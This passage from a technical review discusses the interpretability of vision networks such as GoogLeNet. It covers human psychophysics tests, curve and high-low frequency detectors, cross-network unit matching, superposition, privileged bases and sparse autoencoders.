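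According to Colin and colleagues, however, the differences between networks in the automated comparison came mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. A network could therefore have a lower average than GoogLeNet even if most of its units were just as clear.

The automated score removes the problem of small samples, but not any fault in the task. The researchers judged the program by how well it matched people's answers. If people can often answer correctly without understanding a unit, the program will probably also give high scores to units that people don't understand.

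### Can people answer by elimination?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can choose the correct photograph without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the images that activate a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can simply choose the other one.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50 per cent if the task measured only their understanding of what activates it.

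They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50, in 2,480 trials with 62 people, and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, in 1,840 trials with 46 people. Both results are significantly above chance. In the original experiment, Colin and colleagues note, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 had scored 80. They therefore subtract each network's new baseline from its score:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
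| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

After the subtraction, the transformer comes out ahead. But the last row, which is not part of their analysis, shows that the reversal depends on the method of correction. Suppose that people understand a unit in a fraction k of the trials and otherwise do only as well as the baseline b. Their score is then k + (1 − k)·b, which gives

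k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The value of k is 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 (0.230 / 0.400) and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32 (0.264 / 0.464), so the two networks are nearly equal by this method. The control experiment is good evidence that the original order is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

Whether elimination should count as a mistake is also debatable. The images that activate a unit least provide some information about it, and three of Borowski's participants said these images played an important role in their decisions. But they help more with some networks than with others. A network whose units respond least to one obvious kind of object will get a higher score, even if it is hard to tell what activates those units most.

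GoogLeNet was not part of the control experiment, so nobody has measured its baseline. That baseline could change its ranking, because the two networks tested have baselines 6.4 points apart, while their original scores differ by only 3. If GoogLeNet had scored 83 per cent, for example, a baseline of 54 would put it 29 points above its baseline and ahead of both networks, but a baseline of 60 would put it only 23 points above, level with ResNet-50 and behind the transformer. Its place at the top with natural exemplars is therefore unsettled, as is its place with optimized images, for which no network has a measured baseline.

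Elimination is less of a problem for the finding that photographs explain GoogLeNet's units better than optimized images do. Borowski and colleagues also tested people without the weakly activating images, so there was nothing to eliminate. With a single strongly activating image, people scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and about 64 per cent if it was an optimized image. People also scored higher with photographs when they saw nine strongly activating images and no weakly activating ones.

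### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using two other tasks, in which participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong photograph. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text. The study tested directions from sparse autoencoders rather than units, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2023.

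Participants first saw an image optimized with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

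The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

score = 0.5 · p / m if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

For example, if m is 0.6 and someone clicks on a pixel with p = 0.9, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click on a pixel of average strength always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the picture. Every network therefore has the same reference point, which the photograph task lacked.

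The researchers scored the descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, as measured by a CLIP model. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
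| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The size of the gap depended on how the heatmaps were made. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S.

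As in 2023, the more capable networks were not easier to understand. Accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures, although with six networks only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did score much higher, with significant correlations for clicks (0.91) and plausibility (0.99). This makes sense, since people can point at a localized feature such as a wheel more easily than at a general impression of a street.

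This study didn't test GoogLeNet or any other convolutional network, so it can't show whether GoogLeNet would score above or below the transformers. It suggests a possible reason why an older network might do well. GoogLeNet was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, as the two best-scoring transformers were, and its convolutional filters each cover a limited area of the picture. Researchers would need to run the same test on GoogLeNet to find out whether its features are more local than those of newer networks, and whether that makes them easier to understand.

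People rated their confidence highest for DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least in their descriptions of them. This matters for GoogLeNet's reputation because the 2018 remark about its neurons was also an impression.

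## Do the features and circuits found in GoogLeNet appear in other networks?

Researchers have found two kinds of feature from GoogLeNet's early layers, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in several other convolutional networks. They also found that similar weights produce the high-low frequency detectors in three of those networks. The evidence for later layers is much weaker. Even two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, have few closely matching units in their later layers.

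### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues based the universality hypothesis on the widely accepted observation that the first layer of a network trained on photographs learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. They argued that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising for the same features to form there in different networks and connect in the same ways.

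To prove that features and circuits recur across networks, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called for researchers to characterize several features carefully and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks with the same weights between them. The evidence in 2020 fell well short of this standard. It covered only a couple of low-level features, and the researchers could not say whether most other features also recur.

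The answer affects how useful the work on GoogLeNet is. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in any network. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few networks of practical importance and hope, as Olah's group puts it, that these stop changing every year. It is also possible that some findings transfer and others don't.

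### Curve detectors

GoogLeNet's best-studied curve detectors are a family of ten units in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these units really detect curves:

1. Optimized images for the units consistently show curves.
2. The photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
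3. Artificial curves activate the unit near its preferred angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. When a photograph is rotated, the unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next angle starts.
5. The weights leading into the unit form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The units that use it in the next layer detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
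7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following the same procedure, produce similar behaviour.

These tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. For instance, the artificial curves rule out that unit mixed3b:379 is a clock detector, because they contain no clocks and still activate it very strongly. The photographs alone might suggest that it is one, since many of those that activate it most strongly show clocks.

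"Curve detector" is still a simplification. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated mixed3b:379. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55 per cent of the unit's total activation over the dataset. Some of the remainder came from faint curves he had missed, but some may have been noise.

The procedure in the weights is fairly simple. The layer before, mixed3a, already contains cruder curve detectors. A unit in mixed3b looks at their activations over a 5×5 grid of positions:

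input to the curve unit = Σⱼ Σₚ wⱼ(p) · aⱼ(p)

Here aⱼ(p) is the activation of earlier unit j at position p in the grid, and wⱼ(p) is its weight. For an earlier detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve the later unit detects. In effect, the later unit detects a small curve running in the right direction at each point on the arc. For earlier detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred angle from one member of the family to the next.

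In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve units by hand, and these approximated GoogLeNet's over a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that they understood how GoogLeNet detects curves, but it doesn't show whether other networks do it the same way.

Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but not the weights that implement them. They planned three articles on curves, the last comparing models, but the Circuits thread lists only the two on the units' behaviour and their weights. The published evidence therefore shows that the feature recurs across networks, but it is only a reasonable guess that the circuit does too.

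One small hint supports that guess. GoogLeNet's curve detectors respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers saw the same quirk in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places. Detecting curves might be useful in any network, but it's harder to explain why so many would share this quirk unless their detectors are built in a similar way. However, wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, so the networks could also have learned the quirk from their training photographs.

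### High-low frequency detectors

The Circuits group found the second feature, high-low frequency detectors, without looking for it while cataloguing the early layers of GoogLeNet. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how the group tested and explained these units.

Optimized images showed the contrast between fine and coarse texture every time, even when the program had to make several different images for the same unit. The photographs that activated one unit most included a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, both sharp against a blurred background. But the units also respond to changes in texture within an object, such as the brushed metal next to the shiny screen of an MP3 player, so they don't only detect object boundaries. The researchers then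 generated artificial patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied both the angle and the difference in frequency. Each unit preferred a narrow range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

To find out how GoogLeNet builds these units, the researchers examined the weights from the previous layer, conv2d2. They used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns:

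W(p, c) ≈ S₁(p) · C₁(c) + S₂(p) · C₂(c)

W(p, c) is the weight from channel c at position p. Each C is a group of channels, with a nonnegative number for how much each channel belongs to it. Each S is a spatial pattern that can be positive in some places and negative in others.

In GoogLeNet, one group of channels responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, almost regardless of the textures' angle. All units in the family used the same two groups but differed in their spatial patterns. Each unit's pattern was nearly the same for both groups, but with the signs reversed.

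Suppose a unit takes input from only two places, left and right. Its weights for the fine-texture group are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights for the coarse-texture group are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The table shows the result for four images, assuming each group's activation is 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere.

| Left | Right | Contribution of fine group | Contribution of coarse group | Total |
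|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer sets negative totals to zero, so only the first image activates the unit.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses these units mostly to detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest weights from the family, eight help to detect various kinds of boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer texture. For example, a vertical boundary detector receives positive weights both from units that respond more strongly to fine detail on the left and from units that respond more strongly to it on the right.

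*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also shows individual units of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. GoogLeNet's are 33 per cent of the way through. The researchers also found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places.

They repeated the factorization on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each time they got one group of channels for fine textures and one for coarse textures, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. They found similar factors even in networks without the 1×1 reduction that precedes GoogLeNet's units in mixed3a, so that reduction alone doesn't explain the result. This had been a concern because the reduction already forces the weights into something like this form.

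The table below summarizes the published evidence from Olah and colleagues and *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Fine and coarse groups in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VGG19 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | Mentioned, no example | Yes | Yes |
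| InceptionV4 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

The last column is the only direct evidence here that a circuit recurs, and it covers one step between neighbouring layers. A factorization into two parts always returns two parts, so the evidence is that those parts look like fine and coarse textures in every network. The researchers judged this resemblance from optimized images. For GoogLeNet, they also measured how each group responds to artificial textures of different frequencies, which is a stronger check. They traced how later units use the detectors in GoogLeNet but not in the other networks.

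Still, this comes closer than anything else in the Circuits thread to the standard in *Zoom In*. The feature was unexpected, it appears at a similar depth in quite different architectures, and three of those networks seem to build it the same way.

### How much depends on the architecture?

The Circuits researchers found that the first layer of every vision model they examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. GoogLeNet has both, but its versions are messier than those in other models. The researchers suspect that the training signal didn't reach the early layers very well, since GoogLeNet predates batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, but they say they have no way of knowing.

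Architecture can also affect where a feature forms in a network. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) studied networks with parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. The first two layers of AlexNet have two such branches, because its designers had to split the network across two GPUs. In the first layer, one branch learned black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other learned detectors for broad areas of colour.

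This division reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when the first few layers of other architectures are split in two, and when those models are trained on Places instead of ImageNet.

In GoogLeNet's modules, the branch with the 5×5 filters is often specialized. In mixed3b, all 30 units that the researchers classed as curve-related are in this branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. If each of the 30 had been assigned to a branch at random, the chance of this would be about (96/480)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of that layer's 256 units.

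These probabilities are a little too low, because the researchers chose the families after looking at the units. But no reasonable correction would raise 1 in 10²¹ enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation, since curves may need 5×5 filters, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features, yet the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has colour detectors and no curves, while the one in mixed3b has curves and no colour detectors. They suggest a feedback loop in training instead. Once the first part of a branch has learned some ingredients for curves, the second part can most easily learn to detect curves, which makes those ingredients more useful.

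They also looked for the same division in a version of GoogLeNet whose first two layers have no branches. They measured which units in the first layer connect to similar units in the second. The biggest difference was between colour units and black-and-white units, and the next biggest seemed to be in frequency. Training on Places gave the same result. This suggests that branches mostly expose a grouping that would exist anyway. A small network with four branches in its first layer also fitted the pattern, since its branches differed in frequency as well as colour.

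For curves, the evidence from other networks is much weaker. Branches that specialize in curves seem to be common, but the researchers carefully studied only GoogLeNet's. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes the earlier observations of branch specialization as qualitative. It analyses the role of gradient descent in producing this specialization and reports that branched networks for generating images separate animal pictures into meaningful channels such as fur.

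In the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and VGG19, the weights form horizontal stripes, varying a lot from top to bottom and hardly at all from left to right. AlexNet has no such stripes. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues changed the training data and the architecture to find out why.

The researchers trained a simplified network that reliably produced the stripes. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the stripes must come from the photographs. Vertical position is informative in ordinary photographs because the sky is usually at the top. Removing the step that averages each channel over all positions made the stripes disappear. The researchers therefore think the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that averaging would otherwise destroy. AlexNet has no averaging step, so its final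 layers can treat each position differently.

They then repeated both changes on three standard architectures:

| Network | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Final pooling step removed |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Stripes rotate | Stripes disappear |
| ResNet50 | Stripes rotate | Stripes disappear |
| VGG19 | Stripes rotate | Stripes remain |

VGG19 is an exception that Petrov and colleagues don't explain. *Weight Banding* is still useful because it is one of the few studies here that changed a cause and observed the effect. It shows that a pattern can be common just because many networks share a design choice and a kind of training data. The same could be true of some features. If researchers have found curve detectors only in convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs, we can't conclude that a very different network would have them.

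### Matching units automatically

The Circuits researchers looked in other networks for features they already knew, so they were likely to find matches. A fairer estimate of how much networks share would be the proportion of all units in one network that have a counterpart in another.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four networks under conditions very favourable to finding shared features. The networks had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent.

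To compare two units, they ran the validation photographs through both networks and computed the correlation of the activations:

c = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X · σ_Y)

X and Y are the two units' activations, μ is a unit's average activation, and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For each unit in the first network, the researchers looked for the most correlated unit in the same layer of the second. This table gives the share of units whose best match had a correlation above 0.5.

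| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% |

That comes to about 480 of the 1,376 convolutional units, or 35 per cent. Some pairs in the early layers matched almost perfectly. The researchers also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and got qualitatively the same results for the layers they compared.

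These figures are evidence against a strong version of universality, and a different architecture or dataset would presumably lower them further. The two best-known examples, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, are both early features, and networks match best in their early layers. Finding these two in other networks is therefore little evidence that the dog-head and car-part detectors in GoogLeNet's later modules also appear there.

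However, a unit without a match may still represent a feature that the other network has, but spreads over several units. Suppose one network has a unit that responds only to wheels, and the other has units that each mix wheels with other features in equal parts. If the features are independent and vary by the same amount, a unit that mixes n of them has a correlation of 1/√n with the wheel unit. With five features, the correlation is 0.45, so the wheel unit would count as unmatched even though the second network contains all the information about wheels.

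Li and colleagues found some evidence that networks share features in their early layers. They trained a simple linear model to predict each unit in one network from units in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few units. In conv1, the model needed an average of 4.7 units to predict one, and in conv2 it needed 2.5. The predictions were poor from conv3 onwards, and the researchers did not fully understand why. The later layers may differ, or this kind of linear model may be poorly suited to finding what they share.

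### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) later examined the same question in eight much more varied networks, not including GoogLeNet. Five analyse images: three versions of ResNet50 (trained with category labels, with DINO and with CLIP) and two vision transformers, one trained with DINO and one trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The other three (BigGAN, StyleGAN-2 and StyleGAN-XL) generate images.

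The method works as follows:

1. A generator produces 1,600 images, and the program records the activations of its units.
2. The program feeds the same images to one of the other models and records the activations there.
3. It enlarges the smaller grids so that they match, and computes the correlation for every pair of units over all images and positions, whatever layers they come from.
4. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
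5. It repeats this for each of the other models, and keeps the generator's units that have a partner in every one of them.

The program also merges units that represent the same thing, such as several units for faces. About 50 shared concepts typically remained after this. For images of a tench, a fish that people often hold up in photographs, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt as well as the fish. Others were harder to name, such as contours and shading.

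*Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report what share of all units these concepts cover, but it is probably very small. A vision transformer of the size used here has tens of thousands of feed-forward units, so even several matching units per concept would make up around 1 per cent or less. However, a concept was counted only if it appeared in every model, a much stricter requirement than a match between two networks.

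In another respect, the rule is lenient. It requires two units to rank among each other's best matches but sets no minimum correlation, so a unit with no good counterpart could still be paired with a weak one. The 50 concepts are persuasive mainly because the activation maps look alike side by side, which again depends on someone's judgment.

### Correlated units can detect different things

This kind of matching calls for caution mainly because units that detect different features, such as fur and the bodies of dogs, will often be active in the same places, as Olah and colleagues had already pointed out.

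The correlation can be surprisingly high. Suppose a fur unit is active at 10 per cent of positions in a set of photographs, and a dog unit at 8 per cent, all of them furry. If both units are simply on or off, their correlation is

c = (0.08 − 0.10 × 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.88

This is far above the 0.5 threshold that Li and colleagues used, yet a fur coat would activate only one of the units. Because ImageNet has many dogs and few other furry things, a program that matches units only by correlation could easily pair these two.

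*Rosetta Neurons* reports a shared concept that appeared to be a dog's tongue. In one picture, the dog's mouth hid its tongue, but the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and in the DINO-trained ResNet50 were both active where the tongue would have been. Because both were active in the same wrong place, they may well detect the same thing. But they may respond to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear, in which case the label "tongue" would be wrong for both.

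To settle such cases, a researcher has to separate the things that normally occur together, for instance by showing both networks a fur coat and a hairless dog, because more photographs of the same sort won't help. The artificial curves and textures did this for GoogLeNet by removing everything except the property in question. Automatic matching covers thousands of units but can't show what they detect. Researchers can learn a good deal about that from the Circuits tests, but they have run them on only a few families of units.

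### Larger networks and transformers

The newest evidence comes from transformers. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter matching rule to vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared the feed-forward units of three families of vision transformer (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with those of transformers that generate images. They counted two units as shared only if each was the other's best match over 50,000 generated images.

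Larger models had more shared units, but the number grew more slowly than the models did:

shared units = c · Nᵅ

N is the number of units in the models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units (10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4), so the proportion of units that are shared falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. The researchers found exponents in the same range for language models.

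They also ran the matching on untrained networks, which addresses the worry about weak matches. They found very few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with network size. The shared units in trained networks therefore depend on what the networks learned.

The shared units also seemed easier to interpret. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each of several hundred OpenCLIP units and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As the OpenCLIP models got larger, the answer was yes more often for shared units and less often for the others. The test relies on a language model's judgment and covers only the images that most activated each unit.

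Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a network has a limited number of units to divide among its features. The r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^−β, where β is greater than 1. The network performs best when the most important features have clean units of their own and the rest are mixed together in the remaining units. These mixtures differ between networks, so they are hard to match. The number of features with clean units grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of units. If β is 2, for example, a network with four times as many units has twice as many features with clean units.

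The idea fits the observed growth, but β was not measured independently, and the model assumes that all the networks start from the same list of features. It is still a reasonable way to think about GoogLeNet. Curves and changes of texture are useful for recognizing almost anything, so many networks probably have separate units for them. A feature that helps with only a few categories is more likely to be part of a mixture that no other network shares.

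This study and *Rosetta Neurons* show that transformers share some units with other networks, including, in the earlier study, convolutional ones. They don't settle whether transformers have curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors like GoogLeNet's, because the matching programs don't identify what a shared unit detects. Settling that would require repeating the GoogLeNet tests with artificial curves and textures, then comparing weights. The weights would have to be compared differently, because a transformer's feed-forward layer handles each patch separately and so can't arrange weights along an arc of neighbouring positions as GoogLeNet does. If a transformer detects long curves across several patches, attention must combine the pieces, so the two networks could detect the same feature with different circuits.

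### Parallels in animal vision

If similar features form in very different artificial networks, they might form in brains too. Olah and colleagues note that neuroscientists already believed biological networks contain curve detectors. The comb-like quirk may also have a biological parallel. When another group optimized images to excite a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. The Circuits researchers call this weak evidence, and it concerns only a single neuron.

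*Branch Specialization* mentions a larger-scale parallel with the primate visual cortex, where an area called V2 has stripes of different kinds of tissue. One kind contains neurons selective for colour, and another responds to orientation or brightness, much like the two branches of AlexNet. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes say that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions. The artificial networks developed specialized branches without them. Nolan and Hawes also stress that artificial and biological networks differ in major ways.

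All of these parallels are weakened as evidence because the biological finding came first. Researchers who know that brains have curve detectors may recognize them more quickly in a network, and may overlook features that have no biological counterpart. Olah and colleagues therefore thought the evidence for universality would be much stronger if researchers discovered a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and neuroscientists then found it in an animal.

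Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. The feature is suitable because the Circuits researchers had not expected it and because it leads to a specific prediction. Such a neuron should respond when fine texture is on one side of its receptive field and coarse texture is on the other, and much less when the two sides are swapped or one texture fills the whole field. It should also keep responding when the textures change, as long as the same side remains finer. A neuron that passed only the first test might just be responding to one particular pattern.

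## Does the comparison change when features are not single neurons?

The comparison can change. Most of the comparisons so far scored or matched single units, which is fair only if every network is equally likely to represent a feature with a single unit. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested people on two networks and found no significant difference between the networks when they compared units, but one did better when they compared learned directions. They did not include GoogLeNet, but other researchers have found features in it that no single unit represents.

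### Cars among the dogs

Olah and colleagues were surprised that GoogLeNet forms a clean car detector in mixed4c and then spreads the car feature over dog units. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to learn the difference would not explain why it later mixed them.

They think that mixing saves units, and a small example shows how. Suppose that unit u₁ responds to spaniels and cars, and unit u₂ to poodles and cars, with an activation of 1 in each case. The next layer can then compute

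car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

spaniel = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

poodle = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

where ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero.

| Picture | u₁ | u₂ | Car | Spaniel | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel and poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two units are enough for three features, and the only mistake is in the last row, where two dogs look like a car. If such pictures are rare, the mistake matters little. But people asked to say what u₁ and u₂ detect would find both units confusing. A second network with a separate unit for each feature would score much better on this test, although both networks can recognize the same three things.

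Mixed units also make circuits harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Polysemantic units don't prove that a network uses superposition, though. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Superposition requires more features than units, but units can be polysemantic even in a layer with two features and two units, as the rotated dog and wheel detectors were. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, two years after the car example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) still knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network.

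They produced one by choosing the features themselves. A small network had to compress 20 artificial features into five numbers and then recover them:

h = W·x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Training minimized the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. When all features were usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than five. As features became rarer, the network first stored the extra ones in opposite pairs, with a positive number for one feature and a negative number for the other. This shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it doesn't show how much of it GoogLeNet has.

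### Are units better than other directions?

A 2013 study by Szegedy and others reported that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units, while Network Dissection's rotation test on AlexNet found single units more interpretable. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. It gives no figures for this, and the researchers hand-picked the random directions it shows.

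If many random directions show a recognizable theme in the images that activate them most strongly, such a theme is only moderate evidence that a unit corresponds to something the network uses.

Even if units are better than random directions, other directions may be better still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It reports that explanations based on units were less complete and harder for people to interpret than those based on principal components.

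### Why the architecture might matter

Elhage and colleagues propose that two opposing tendencies determine whether features line up with units. Superposition spreads features over shared units, while applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately makes features more likely to line up with single units. They say a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of its units differ from other directions in the layer.

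Without a function applied to each unit separately, the choice of units is arbitrary. If a network only adds to a list of numbers and multiplies it by weights, one can rotate the list, adjust the weights before and after it, and get the same outputs. There is then no obvious reason for training to put a feature on one coordinate rather than a mixture of several.

ReLU changes this. It turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns that into (0, 0). Adjusting the weights cannot bring back what ReLU has removed. (The researchers who rotated AlexNet's activations did so after ReLU, so the next layer could undo the rotation.)

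By this reasoning, convolutional layers and the feed-forward layers of a transformer have a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives both as examples. The transformer's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output, should not have one. Zhu and Cangelosi visualized coordinates of this stream when they compared a transformer with three convolutional networks. This may be one reason the transformer's images looked less clear.

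ResNets also have a running sum, but *Residual Streams*, a personal blog post, argues that this sum has a privileged basis because image networks apply ReLU just before adding. The standard ResNet actually applies the last ReLU in each block just after the addition, but the argument still holds because that ReLU acts on each channel of the sum separately.

However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, discuss evidence that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are special in practice. They ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer. Adam scales the step for each coordinate separately, so it can favour individual coordinates even when the architecture does not. A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,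 uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If one rotated a network's parameters, trained it and reversed the rotation, plain gradient descent would give the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam would give a different one.

Both of these works study language models. GoogLeNet predates Adam, so Adam can't explain why so many of its early features have their own neurons, although ReLU might.

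For vision models, the evidence is less direct. Ghiasi's group got readable images from the feed-forward units of vision transformers but not from their keys, queries and values. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, offers a possible reason. It predicts that keys, queries and values store more features than they have dimensions. Features can also share feed-forward units, but the nonlinearity there makes them interfere with each other much more, so sharing may do more harm.

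In Yamauchi's test, autoencoder directions did better than units for transformers but not for ResNets, which also fits the hypothesis. The test used each network's final features, which follow a ReLU in a standard ResNet but come from the summed stream in a standard vision transformer. But these networks differ in many other ways, so a cleaner experiment would train one architecture with and without a nonlinearity on each unit, then measure how well its features line up with the units.

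### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

Random directions are a poor way to look for features, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to find better ones. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes a strength sᵢ for each direction dᵢ and then tries to rebuild x from them:

sᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ sᵢ·dᵢ

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make the following loss small:

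L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ·‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few directions. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by halving every strength and doubling every length.

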